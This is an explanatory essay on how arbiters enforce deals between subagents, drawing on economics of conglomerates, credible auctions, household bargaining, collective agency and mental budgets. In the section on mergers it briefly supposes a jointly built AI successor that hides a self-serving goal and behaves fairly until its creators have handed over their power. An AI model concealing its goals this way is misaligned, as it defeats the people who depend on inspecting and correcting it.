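Economists have studied arbiters of this kind most thoroughly in companies. In a firm with several businesses, each division wants money to invest, and headquarters divides a limited budget among them. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued that headquarters can do this better than a bank because it can move money from one division's project to another's, which Stein called "winner-picking". A bank can refuse a loan, but it has no authority to move money between its borrowers' projects. Moving $1 million from a project that returns 5 per cent to one that returns 15 per cent earns the firm an extra $100,000, even if headquarters can't raise any more money. In Stein's model, this sometimes works better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects.

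Headquarters doesn't have to be selfless for this to work. A chief executive may want to run a big company, but among companies of the same size she should prefer a valuable one, as Scharfstein and Stein note in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000). If her benefit is worth 1 per cent of the firm's total output, she ranks the ways of dividing the budget exactly as its owners do. An arbiter's self-interest distorts a deal only if the arbiter gains more from some subagents' success than from others', or if it also wants something other than their success.

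Some firms do appear to pick winners. *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms* found that when headquarters gives one plant more resources, it takes capital and workers from the firm's other plants, especially less productive ones, and the productivity of the whole firm rises.

The results also depend on whom headquarters serves. *State Capitalism vs Private Enterprise* (2021) compared private and state-owned business groups in China between 2004 and 2013. It measured each member firm's opportunities by Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by the cost of replacing them. Private groups gave more capital to high-Q firms, while state groups moved capital from high-Q firms to low-Q ones. The state groups' pattern is bad for profits, but their headquarters may still have been loyal, since a government may want something else from its companies, such as steady employment.

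### Why a chief executive may overpay a weak division

Critics of conglomerates often complain that strong divisions subsidise weak ones. Scharfstein and Stein explain this by arguing that division managers bargain with the chief executive, who pays them with the investors' money. Her wish for a bigger company doesn't explain the subsidies, because it gives her no obvious reason to prefer weak divisions.

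Suppose a firm has $10 million to invest. If a division gets I million dollars, the weak one produces √I million and the strong one 2√I million. Total output is highest when the weak division gets $2 million and the strong one $8 million. Each manager values running a division as much as a tenth of its output in cash, so the weak division's manager values his job at $141,000. He has an outside offer worth $200,000. The chief executive can keep him in either of two ways:

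| How she keeps him | Extra pay | Lost output | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises his pay | $59,000 | None | $59,000 |
| Moves $2 million from the strong division to his | None | $172,000 | $17,000 |

A raise costs the chief executive the full amount, because in the model she can spend what is left in the operating budget on things she enjoys, such as travel. She bears only a tenth of the loss when output falls, since she too values output at a tenth of its worth in cash. So she moves the capital, although this costs the firm nearly three times as much as a raise. The strong division's manager loses money for his projects, but he still values his job at $490,000 and has no reason to leave. If the chief executive bore the whole loss of output, she would move only about $0.3 million and cover most of the gap in cash.

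Managers can create this leverage themselves. In the model, they spend working time raising their outside value, for example by giving needless talks at industry events. The manager of a weak division gives up less by doing this because his time produces less at work, and he also has less to enjoy if he stays. In another version, managers keep their accounts so obscure that nobody else could take over.

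The distortion is largest when a firm has one very weak division and one very strong one. If both managers are about to leave, taking capital from one to satisfy the other makes the first more likely to go, so the chief executive pays both in cash and invests efficiently. With two middling divisions, each manager may start looking for outside offers only because he expects the other to do so, which leaves both worse off than if neither had looked.

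Scharfstein and Stein attribute the distortion to the investors' absence from the negotiations. The chief executive and the managers reach a deal that suits them, and the investors bear much of its cost. Stopping the chief executive from spending the operating budget on herself might not help. If she plans to sell shares soon, she still has a reason to hold down wages, because lower wages raise reported profits.

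### The same pattern under a loyal headquarters

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) predicts similar subsidies without assuming that headquarters has selfish aims. In its model, headquarters serves the firm but has limited power over the divisions. Money flows to the better projects when the divisions have similar resources and opportunities, but it can flow to the least efficient division when they differ a lot.

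*The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains the argument with Gucci's handbags and perfumes. Both lines earn more if both protect the brand's reputation for quality, but either could make a quick profit in ways that damage it. The temptation is greater when the divisions are unequal. Headquarters can't simply order the managers to cooperate, so it gives the weaker division extra money to make cooperation more attractive.

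Someone who sees only the budget can't tell this headquarters from a disloyal one. Both send too much money to the weak division, but this one does it to get the best result its limited power allows, while the disloyal one does it to save itself money.

We can test whether an arbiter has interests of its own by changing what it stands to gain. Scharfstein and Stein cite an earlier study by Scharfstein, which found that investment in a conglomerate's divisions hardly responded to the opportunities in their industries, but responded more when top managers owned a larger share of the firm. Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts this effect of ownership. If headquarters already served the owners, its managers should not need shares to invest well.

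### How strong the evidence is

Rajan and colleagues tested their predictions on American firms. In the working-paper version, which used 108,050 yearly records of individual business segments from 1979 to 1993, diversified firms were worth on average 9.6 per cent less than firms with a single line of business, though some were worth more. Rajan and colleagues found that firms with more diverse opportunities misallocated more money, and that both diversity and misallocation were associated with a larger discount.

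The main weakness is how opportunities are measured. Divisions have no share price of their own, so researchers usually give each one the typical Q of its industry. If a division has better prospects than its industry, money sent to it will look wasted when it isn't. Whited (2001), in *Is It Inefficient Investment that Causes the Diversification Discount?*, used a method that allows for errors in Q and found no evidence of inefficient allocation.

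Judith Chevalier raised a related concern in 1999, that conglomerates' divisions may differ from independent firms in unmeasured ways. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein responded by following the same divisions before and after they left a conglomerate. The divisions' investment was markedly less sensitive to Tobin's Q before they left. The comparison answers much of Chevalier's objection, but it still relies on Q.

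Even a real discount wouldn't prove that headquarters misuses its power. Brusco and Panunzi show in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* that picking winners can itself lower a firm's value. Managers who like having money to invest work less hard if headquarters will give what they earn to another division. Headquarters may do better by promising to leave some of the money where it was earned. An arbiter can therefore harm its subagents by doing what is best at each moment, so it, like them, may need to bind itself in advance.

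The models show that an arbiter's interests or weakness can skew a deal in a predictable direction, but how often this happens in real firms is much less certain.

### Who enforces against the enforcer?

Investors can appoint a board to watch the chief executive, but then somebody has to watch the board. Each new overseer may have interests of its own, so adding overseers never solves the problem alone. The regress stops only if, at some level, whoever applies the rules does best by keeping them.

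Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, studied an auctioneer who wants as much revenue as possible and speaks to each bidder privately. They worked out when such an auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules undetected. They call a departure from the rules safe if each bidder could have seen the same thing from an honest auctioneer, had the other bidders valued the object differently. The rules are credible if no safe departure gives the auctioneer more revenue on average.

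In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the auctioneer should charge $60, but she can charge $99 and claim that somebody else bid that much. The winner can't tell, so the rules aren't credible. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

A first-price auction doesn't have this problem. Winners pay what they bid, so an invented rival can't raise the price after the bids are in. But bidders then have a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them.

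In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The auctioneer could keep raising it by inventing rivals, but the last real bidder might quit. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the second-last bidder drops out at $60. Selling now brings in $60. If the auctioneer pushes the price to $70, the remaining bidder has a 3/4 chance of staying, so the auctioneer expects only $52.50. For values like these, an auctioneer with no other use for the object should start the bidding at $50, and above that price inventing rivals never raises her expected revenue. Bidders also do best by being honest, which means staying in until the price reaches what the object is worth to them.

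Akbarpour and Li proved that an auction that maximises revenue and charges only the winner can have at most two of three properties: it is credible, honest bidding is the best strategy, and each person needs to bid only once. Honest bidding isn't the best strategy in a first-price auction, a second-price auction isn't credible, and an ascending auction takes many rounds.

### Innocent explanations inside a composite

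This result complicates the search for rules that make subagents report honestly. The second-price auction is a simple case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which remove a subagent's reason to exaggerate. But an arbiter that keeps the payments has a reason to exaggerate what the other subagents reported.

The biased arbiter in the energy example can also exploit private reports. If the deal is to split ten units equally, giving the second subagent 2 units clearly breaks it. Suppose instead that the deal counts the first subagent double on days when it reports a high need, and equally on other days, and that only the arbiter receives the report. A share of 2 could then be honest, so the arbiter can choose 8 and 2 every day without any single division proving that it cheated. A more flexible deal can use energy better, but it also gives the arbiter more opportunity to cheat.

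That room shrinks over time. If the second subagent knows that the first has a high need on half of all days, independently from day to day, the chance of ten shares of 2 in a row under an honest arbiter is only 1 in 1,024. The arbiter can still cheat occasionally, but not always.

An arbiter with private information about itself can also use that information to excuse breaking the rules. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) consider a seller whose cost only she knows. In their example, each of two bidders values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the seller's cost is 0, she should accept bids of 1 or 5/3, and if it is 0.7, only a bid of 2. Suppose her cost is 0 and the first bidder has offered 5/3. If she is honest, she will get 5/3. If she tells the second bidder that her cost is 0.7, she has a 50% chance of getting 2 and can otherwise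 take the first bid, so she expects about 1.83. Because she gains by lying, even the best first-price auction is not credible here.

Banchio and colleagues show that an ascending auction still works, and that publicly announcing the minimum price makes the first-price auction credible again. Subagents could protect themselves similarly by comparing what the arbiter has told each of them.

Credible rules end the regress without adding another overseer, but they work only if the subagents can penalize a breach themselves. The ascending auction keeps the auctioneer honest because a bidder can walk away. A subagent that notices a breach but has nothing to withdraw gives the arbiter no reason to stop.

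### Keeping faith after a merger

A merger can take away the subagents' power to withdraw. Ngo worried about this in the case of a married couple who let one spouse make every decision. Once she holds all the power, she gains nothing by continuing to consider the other's interests. Ngo thought most people would rather keep some power, even if it leads to inefficient decisions, and that countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

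But the merged decision-maker could be built to want to honour the deal. The spouse is tempted because she had interests of her own before she got power. An agent whose only goal is to maximise √x₁ + √x₂ needs no incentive to choose 5 and 5. Dai's *trade or merge?* makes a related comparison with companies. When two companies merge, they save on bargaining and enforcing contracts, but they face higher agency costs, the losses from managers pursuing their own aims. Those costs might be much lower for two AIs that build a joint successor.

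This answers Ngo's point about incentives, but the parties must then build the new agent correctly. They have to inspect its goal directly rather than infer it from behavior, because an agent that wants 8 and 2 could choose 5 and 5 until the original parties had handed over their power. Ngo doubted that such inspection would be possible for neural networks. The goal must also stay the same afterwards, since nobody will be left to correct it.

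Ngo also observed that simple, clearly stated goals make mergers easier. Companies can merge partly because they have something close to an explicit goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages helped to unite Spain because the fairly simple interests of the royal families stood in for the more complicated interests of their countries. Ngo suggested that a dictator could similarly agree to join a small council that controlled advanced AI, while a democracy would be more divided over giving its current leader so much power. In such cases the arbiters merge on terms that suit themselves, and the result may be more unified than its parts were but serve their interests less well.

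Ngo has also suggested why a powerful agent might keep its agreements even if nobody built it to. It may expect stronger agents to overtake it one day. If powerful agents generally devote some of their resources to the values of the weaker agents that came before them, each can expect the same from its successors and has less reason to fight them. An arbiter might honour its subagents' deal for this reason, but only if it expects to lose power and thinks its own conduct affects how its successors will treat it.

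## Testing from outside whether a group acts as one agent

An outsider usually can't inspect a composite's arbiter or read the deal it enforces, so they have to judge from what the composite chooses. A single choice can't show whether the composite acts as one agent, because any efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. The observer can tell only by seeing how the composite's choices respond to a change in prices, incomes or the subagents' power.

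Economists have mostly run such tests on families. A couple is only a loose analogy for the parts of one agent. Spouses had separate lives before they married and can go back to them. They have their own incomes, and some of what they buy, such as clothes, clearly belongs to one of them. Researchers can also compare couples with people who live alone, but they can't observe how the part of an agent that wants to rest would spend an evening without the part that wants to work. Most couples also have no arbiter apart from habit and the divorce courts. The mathematics still applies to subagents because it depends only on how a group combines its members' preferences.

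### Who receives the money

If a family has one utility function and a shared budget, its purchases depend on its total income and not on who receives it. Economists call this income pooling.

If the family bargains instead, what it buys can depend on who receives the income. Suppose Alice has £180 a week and Bob has £220, and sharing a flat saves them £100, so together they have £500 to spend. Let each one's utility equal the amount spent on them, and let living apart be the disagreement point. Under Nash bargaining, each gets what they would have alone plus half of the saving, which is £230 for Alice and £270 for Bob. If £20 of Bob's income now goes to Alice instead, they get £250 each. The family still has £500 to spend, so if it had one utility function, it would have kept buying the same things.

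Comparing families in which wives earn more with families in which they earn less is a poor test, because a woman with a well-paid job may buy more clothes for work. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used a change that families hadn't chosen. In the late 1970s the British government replaced a tax allowance that mostly went to fathers with a substantial cash benefit paid to mothers. Family Expenditure Survey records show that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing at the same time.

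Fashions and prices also changed in those years, but later work on the same episode found no similar shift among couples without children, whom the reform didn't cover. The name "child benefit" may have encouraged parents to spend more on children's clothes, but that wouldn't explain the rise in spending on women's clothes.

The British result is good evidence against a fixed utility function over the family's purchases. It also counts against a deal made before the reform that permanently fixed how much weight each spouse's preferences get. It doesn't show that the spouses bargained efficiently, and not all families do. In rural Burkina Faso, households put less labour and fertiliser into plots farmed by women than into comparable plots farmed by men, although moving some to the women's plots would have raised the total harvest. To tell whether a family bargains efficiently, an observer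 needs a prediction that every efficient bargain must satisfy.

### Matching responses to prices

One test uses price changes. Suppose the price of coffee rises slightly, and someone gives the household just enough money to afford its old basket of goods. The household may then buy more tea. If it has one utility function, a penny on the price of coffee changes its tea purchases by exactly as much as a penny on the price of tea changes its coffee purchases, provided it is compensated in both cases. This is the Slutsky symmetry condition, and the table of all such responses is the Slutsky matrix.

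The condition follows from having a single standard of satisfaction. At any set of prices, there is a lowest cost at which a basket of goods can reach a given level of utility. Raising the price of tea by a penny raises this cost by a penny for each packet of tea in the basket, so the amount of tea is the rate at which the cost rises with tea's price. The effect of coffee's price on the amount of tea is therefore its effect on that rate. The effect of tea's price on the amount of coffee is the same number, because the order of two small price rises doesn't change their combined effect on the cost.

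The same condition applies to work, since a wage is the price of an hour of leisure. A compensated rise in the wife's wage should change the husband's hours by as much as a compensated rise in his wage changes hers. Studies of couples have rejected this too.

Alice and Bob have £100 to spend on tea, coffee and bread, each at £1 a packet, and they split the money evenly. Alice spends 80 per cent of her share on tea and the rest on bread, while Bob spends half of his on coffee and half on bread. Together they buy 40 packets of tea, 25 of coffee and 35 of bread. If coffee goes up by 1 per cent and they are given the extra 25p they need to afford the old basket, they spend 40 per cent of it on tea, which buys 0.10 more packets. If tea goes up by 1 per cent instead, they need an extra 40p and spend a quarter of it on coffee, which also buys 0.10 more packets. The two responses will always match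 as long as the split stays fixed, but a bargain that changes the split can break this symmetry.

Now suppose prices also affect how well each of them could live alone, and so affect the split.

| Price that rises by 1 per cent | Alice's new share | Extra tea | Extra coffee | Extra bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 49.7% | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Coffee | 50.1% | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Bread | 50.2% | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

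These changes add to the earlier ones. A rise in the price of coffee now increases purchases of tea by 0.18 packets, while a rise in the price of tea increases purchases of coffee by 0.25. An observer who assumed one utility function would see a contradiction.

But the departure from symmetry has a pattern. Every row of the table is a multiple of every other row, because prices affect the bargain only by moving money between Alice and Bob, and each pound moved has the same effect whatever caused the move. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank one. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations*, proved that this holds for any efficient household of two, however its members settle their conflicts. Its Slutsky matrix has the form

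S = Σ + u vᵀ,

where Σ is symmetric, uᵢ is the effect of a shift in the weights on purchases of good i, and vⱼ is the effect of a compensated rise in price j on the weights. If the weights never respond to prices, v is zero and the household passes the test for one utility function.

They applied these conditions to a series of Canadian household spending surveys. The data on people living alone were consistent with symmetry. The data on couples were not, but they were consistent with symmetry plus a matrix of rank one.

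The rejection of symmetry for couples is more convincing because symmetry wasn't rejected for single people. If it had failed for everyone, the problem might have been the data or the assumed shape of the demand curves. The couples' success with the weaker condition is less impressive, since that condition is easier to meet. With fewer than five goods, the rank condition can't fail at all.

The data on single people also bear on whether one person's subagents act as one agent. If the subagents bargained over purchases, and ordinary prices shifted their bargaining weights, single people's purchases should violate symmetry, as couples' purchases do. The Canadian data show no sign of this. One explanation is that a person's weights don't depend on ordinary prices, even if they change for other reasons. Another is that any violations were too small for surveys of this kind to detect.

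The rank test would be hard to apply to a mind in any case. A household of k members has k − 1 relative weights that can move, so its departure from symmetry can have a rank of up to k − 1. A household can fail the test only if the observer tracks at least 2k + 1 goods. For a mind with ten subagents, the observer would have to track at least 21 goods, and would first need to know that there were ten subagents.

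The idea also applies to changes other than prices. Suppose a change in the divorce law and a change in who receives a benefit both affect Alice's power without affecting anyone's tastes or the total budget. Each should then change purchases of tea, coffee and bread in the ratio 8 : −5 : −3, although one may change them much more than the other. If the ratios differ, something besides a single pair of weights is affecting purchases.

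### Whether couples keep to their first deal

Price tests show whether the weights respond to prices, but not whether the spouses can hold each other to a plan. An observer has to follow couples over time to learn that.

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, compared two models of a couple whose members have their own preferences. The couple can commit to a plan for the future in one model but not in the other. Both models lead to an Euler equation, the condition that spending a little more today should be worth as much as saving that money and spending it later. If the couple can commit, news about one spouse's prospects may change how much they have to spend, but not the weights they use to divide it. If they can't, anything that changes a spouse's power adds terms to the equation. The first equation is a special case of the second, so Mazzocco could test commitment by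 checking whether the additional terms were zero.

Mazzocco strongly rejected commitment using data from the American Consumer Expenditure Survey. A household with one utility function is a special case of the model with commitment, so the result also counts against a single household utility function. *Household Intertemporal Behavior*, an earlier draft by Mazzocco, had found that the standard restrictions held for households with one adult and failed for households with several, as in the Canadian surveys.

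Some couples, like Constantine and Patience, may look inconsistent only because the spouses differ in patience, even though each spouse is perfectly consistent. In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) looked for individual preferences that could account for each household's purchases exactly. When they let spouses' discount rates differ a little, consistent individuals could account for the choices of 98.4 per cent of the households. But they followed each household for only a short time, and a few observations are easy to explain, so the result shows only that differing patience is a possible explanation.

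Mazzocco's test also doesn't show what the couples did instead of committing fully. They might have bargained afresh every year, or kept to a deal until one of them was tempted to leave. In *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) distinguished these cases by looking at past news as well as current news.

| How the household decides | Does current wage news move the weights? | Does past wage news still matter? |
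|---|---|---|
| One utility function | There are no weights to move | No |
| Full enforcement | No | No |
| Partial enforcement | Yes, if it tempts someone to leave | Yes |
| A fresh bargain every period | Yes | No |

The third row has the same memory as the Alice who received six cakes a day because of an expired offer.

Wages are convenient because it is clear which spouse earns them, and the theory predicts the direction of each effect. If an unexpected wage rise two years ago strengthened a wife's bargaining position, she should now work less than she otherwise would, and her husband should work more. Theloudis and colleagues looked for this pattern in American records from 1999 to 2019 of married couples in which both spouses worked. They controlled for family income and wealth, since a richer couple may want more leisure. A wealth effect would also push both spouses' hours in the same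 direction, unlike the predicted bargaining effect.

They rejected both full commitment and fresh bargaining. Past rises in their own wages reduced both husbands' and wives' working hours, and past rises in wives' wages increased their husbands' hours. The estimated effect of husbands' past rises on their wives' hours was in the predicted direction, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The sample also includes only couples who stayed together for at least three survey rounds, two years apart, so it leaves out couples whose deals broke down completely.

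A newer set of tests can also reject partial enforcement, by checking whether past wages move hours worked in the wrong direction. *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labour Supply* (Velilla, Theloudis and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to 15 European countries. The tests rejected full commitment and fresh bargaining in all but four countries, and did not reject partial enforcement.

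The average hides large differences between couples. In the American data, many couples showed no bargaining effects at all. Theloudis and colleagues point out that their test cannot tell full commitment from a single utility function, because it tracks changes in the weights and there are none in either case. A couple that shows no trace of bargaining may have a perfectly enforced deal, they may agree about everything, or one of them may make the decisions.

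### When a one-agent model predicts a group

Household researchers have to wait for governments or employers to change something, but in a simulation the observer can change the members directly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) bases its definition of a collective agent on such interventions. The definition uses a detailed causal model of the members, a simpler model in which the group is one agent with one goal, and a translation that turns each change to the members into a change in the simple model. The group counts as one agent if, after every such change, the simple model predicts the same behaviour as the detailed one.

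Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is an actor-critic system, a common design for AI that learns by trial and error. One part, the critic, tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. The other, the actor, picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at reward, since the critic's only goal is accuracy and the actor's only goal is a high prediction. But if a designer changes which actions are rewarded, the critic's predictions change and the actor follows them. So the pair responds exactly as a single reward-maximising agent would, at least in the one-step case they analyse.

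Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee that a group acts as one agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, and each receives a payoff of 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 for both players. But if each player expects the other to choose 0, each does best by choosing 0 too, so neither switches. An arbiter could move them both to 1 without settling any conflict of interest, because they have none.

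The definition must exclude trivial cases, since anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require a non-trivial agent to change its behaviour in response to at least some changes in its circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members never adjust to their surroundings can't form such an agent.

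### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To measure how closely a group fits the definition, they simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

a q − b q² − d Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. So citizens gain from their own country's pollution, but less and less as it grows, and they all suffer from the total. The researchers intervened by lowering the citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might.

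In the simple model, each country is one agent, and its utility is assumed to have the same form:

A q − B q² − D Q².

If every country does the best it can given what the others do, each one pollutes

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) Q.

The researchers estimated D/B by changing preferences only in the other countries and recording how the country responded to the new world total. They then trained a neural network to predict A/B for each country from any set of changes to the 1,000 citizens, assuming that these changes do not affect D/B. After 1,000 training examples, they tested the model on 500 new ones. The baseline predicted that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention level.

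| Voting rule | Effect of the one-agent model on the error | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Cuts it by 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | Cuts it by 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | Raises it by 9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The first row is mainly a check that the method works. With Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, the citizens report honestly and the country maximises the sum of their utilities. That sum has the same form as each citizen's utility function, so the simple model is exactly right by construction. The remaining error comes from the neural network.

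Median voting, in which each country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels, is more informative because nobody in the country adds up utilities. The good fit still isn't very surprising, because at any moment the country does what its median citizen would do, and that citizen has a utility function of the assumed form. An intervention may change which citizen is the median, and the network has to learn that.

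Under random dictator, each country maximises the utility function of whichever citizen the lottery picks, so the function changes from draw to draw. The observer's model is given what happened to the citizens' preferences but not who won the lottery. Much of the error is therefore noise from the lottery that no single forecast could remove, which is why the baseline also does so badly. A fairer comparison would test whether the model predicts the average outcome over many draws.

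Even the two good results are weaker evidence that a country acts as one agent than they appear from the percentages. The neural network can give a country a new value of A/B after every intervention, and for any level of pollution there is a value that fits. Suppose D/B is 0.1. If a country pollutes 10 when the world total is 50, an A/B of 30 explains it. If it pollutes 12 when the total is 52, an A/B of 34.4 explains that. So a country with no goal could score well if its pollution depended on its citizens' preferences in a way the network could learn. The score measures how predictable the country is, and the assumption that the country maximises something contributes little to it.

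The interventions were also narrow. They changed only how much citizens gained from pollution, never the voting rule, the citizens' power or their chance to leave. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. A harder test would make each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens, hold it fixed, and then predict how the country responds when everything abroad changes.

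## Mental budgets as partly enforced deals

The Canadian spending data showed no sign that ordinary prices shift the balance between one person's subagents. People's own budgets give a closer view. Suppose Alice allows herself £100 a month for going out and £100 for clothes. By the 20th she has spent the going-out money, and a friend offers to sell her a concert ticket for £30. She says no, although she has £60 left for clothes and would enjoy the concert more than another shirt.

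Economists call this mental accounting. People label money for one purpose and don't freely use it for another, whereas standard theory treats money as fungible, meaning that a pound can pay for anything, wherever it came from. Thaler (2018), in *From Cashews to Nudges*, gives the example of a family that has an expensive evening at the theatre early in the week and is then less likely to eat out at the weekend, but may still go shopping. Zhang, Sussman and colleagues, in *How Consumers Budget*, found that over 90 per cent of people who budget use categories. More than 85 per cent would cut their spending or revise the limit after overspending in a category, but fewer than 30 per cent would change anything after underspending.

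We can read Alice's budget as a deal between a part of her that wants to go out and a part that wants clothes, with self-control as an imperfect enforcer. This is only an interpretation, because the studies of budgeting record what people buy and which gambles they choose, and none observed subagents making an agreement.

### The planner and the doer

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977, final version 1981) contains the economic model closest to an arbiter. It models a person as an organisation with a doer, who cares only about pleasure now, and a planner, who maximises the sum of the doer's utilities over time. If we count the doer at each date as a separate subagent, the planner is an arbiter that applies a weighted sum.

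The planner can control the doer in two ways. One is commitment, which removes an option. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were devouring, and they thanked him, although they could have stopped eating on their own. The other is guilt, which leaves the option open but makes it less enjoyable. Thaler compares guilt to a tax on each bite. Guilt can spoil even the bites that the planner allows, whereas the penalties in the earlier examples of partial enforcement applied only if someone broke the deal.

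Shefrin and Thaler (1988), in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*, added mental accounts to the model. They divided a household's wealth into current income, current assets and future income, and assumed that people are most tempted to spend current income and least tempted to spend future income. In a version from Shefrin (2025), *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, once a person starts spending from an account, restraint takes more willpower the more money she leaves in it, so starting to spend from another account increases the willpower she needs.

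To see how the fee works, suppose Alice has £100 of income this week and £100 in savings. Her utility this week is log c, where c is her spending in tens of pounds. If she touches her savings, she also loses 0.002(20 − c)² of utility from the effort of not spending the rest.

| Spending | Utility this week |
|---|---|
| £100, savings untouched | 2.30 |
| £101 | 2.12 |
| £110 | 2.24 |
| £120 | 2.36 |

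Taking a small sum from her savings leaves her worse off than taking nothing. She breaks even only at about £115, so she will either leave the savings alone or take a substantial sum. Shefrin compares entry fees to guardrails because they discourage people from dipping into an account but may not stop them.

In this model the planner decides how much willpower to apply, and the doer then decides how much to spend. Shefrin, who helped invent the model, argues that evidence from the past three decades supports it better than its main competitor, in which a person's present self plays a strategic game against her future selves. His comparison doesn't test the model against one in which the planner always controls spending.

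The doer never agrees to anything, so the planner imposes a plan rather than brokering a deal. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes something closer to a deal. He compares personal rules to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's present and future motives. In this game, each player gains by cheating in any one round, but everyone does better if all cooperate.

Suppose Alice can have a reward of 6 today or 10 tomorrow, and she divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. If she considers only this choice, today's reward is worth 6 and tomorrow's is worth 5, so she doesn't wait. Now suppose she will face the same choice four days in a row, starting today, and expects to repeat today's decision each time. Never waiting is worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5, and always waiting is worth 5 + 3.33 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.83, so she waits. She keeps to this rule without an arbiter to enforce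 it, because a breach today would give her reason to expect more breaches. Ngo suggested that self-trust could hold a coalition together in much the same way.

### Gambles judged one at a time

Mental accounts separate sums of money that people could use together. Narrow framing, also called narrow bracketing, similarly separates choices, so people judge each one by itself even when only the combined result matters to them.

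In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to read two decisions and then answer both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss, and 73 per cent chose both together. Adding up the results shows what they gave up:

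| Pair | 25 per cent chance | 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss (the popular pair) | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

The second pair offers the same chances with $10 more in either case. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) recounts that everyone chose the second pair when Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined results directly.

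The mistake arises because the two gambles carry the same risk. The risky loss is the risky gain with $1,000 subtracted from each outcome. The risky gain is worth $250 on average, so people who prefer the sure $240 give up $10 to avoid the risk. They then accept the same risk in the second decision without being paid for it. If they reversed both choices, they would bear the same risk and have $10 more.

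Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that for almost anyone who judges gambles separately, some pair of independent decisions leads to a result that everyone who prefers more money to less would consider worse. The exception is people whose willingness to pay to avoid a risk stays the same when we add a fixed sum to every prize. They also proved that even a slight tendency to judge gambles separately is enough to produce this result.

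Their experiments repeated the original problem with different people and stakes:

| Participants and stakes | Chose the worse pair | Chose it when shown combined results |
|---|---|---|
| Students, up to £10, real money | 28% | 0% |
| Students, up to £10, hypothetical | 34% | – |
| Students, up to £1,000, hypothetical | 54% | – |
| American survey, up to $1,000, hypothetical | 66% | 6% |

People therefore still make the mistake with real money, though it was less common at small stakes. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 89 per cent of people frame choices narrowly, on the strong assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk. In another of their problems, 29 per cent chose the worse pair even when they saw the combined results, so narrow framing can't explain every such mistake.

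These experiments show that many people don't combine their choices, but they don't show that people treat each choice in complete isolation. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) tested both possibilities for each participant. Some decisions had two parts, and only the combined total counted. A narrow framer should choose the same way from a set of options whether it appears alone or as part of a larger decision, while a broad framer should choose consistently among the totals.

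Depending on the experiment, 40 to 43 per cent of participants made choices consistent with narrow framing, and 0 to 16 per cent made choices consistent with broad framing. When Ellis and Freeman allowed for errors and for how easy each pattern is to satisfy, narrow framing best described 74 per cent of participants and broad framing 13 per cent. In an experiment that assigned known values to fictitious goods, narrow framers earned on average $1.34 less than broad framers from the two-part decisions.

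In another of their experiments, participants divided money between two strangers. In one part of a two-part decision, the narrow framers gave the strangers $7.75 and $8.25 on average. The broad framers gave them $14 and $2 in that part and $0 and $12 in the other, so each stranger ended up with $14. Both groups seem to value equality, but the narrow framers applied it to each part and the broad framers to the total. Narrow framing is therefore weak evidence of subagents with different goals, because a person may have a single goal and apply it to one piece of a problem at a time.

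### Budgets that bind and leak

People have to set a monthly limit before they know the month's opportunities, so they will sometimes put too much money in one category and too little in another. Heath and Soll (1996), in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, reported three studies in which people set budgets and sometimes bought less in a category than they otherwise would have. The effect was larger for purchases highly typical of their category. This suggests that people keep a running total, since an unusual purchase is easier to leave out of it.

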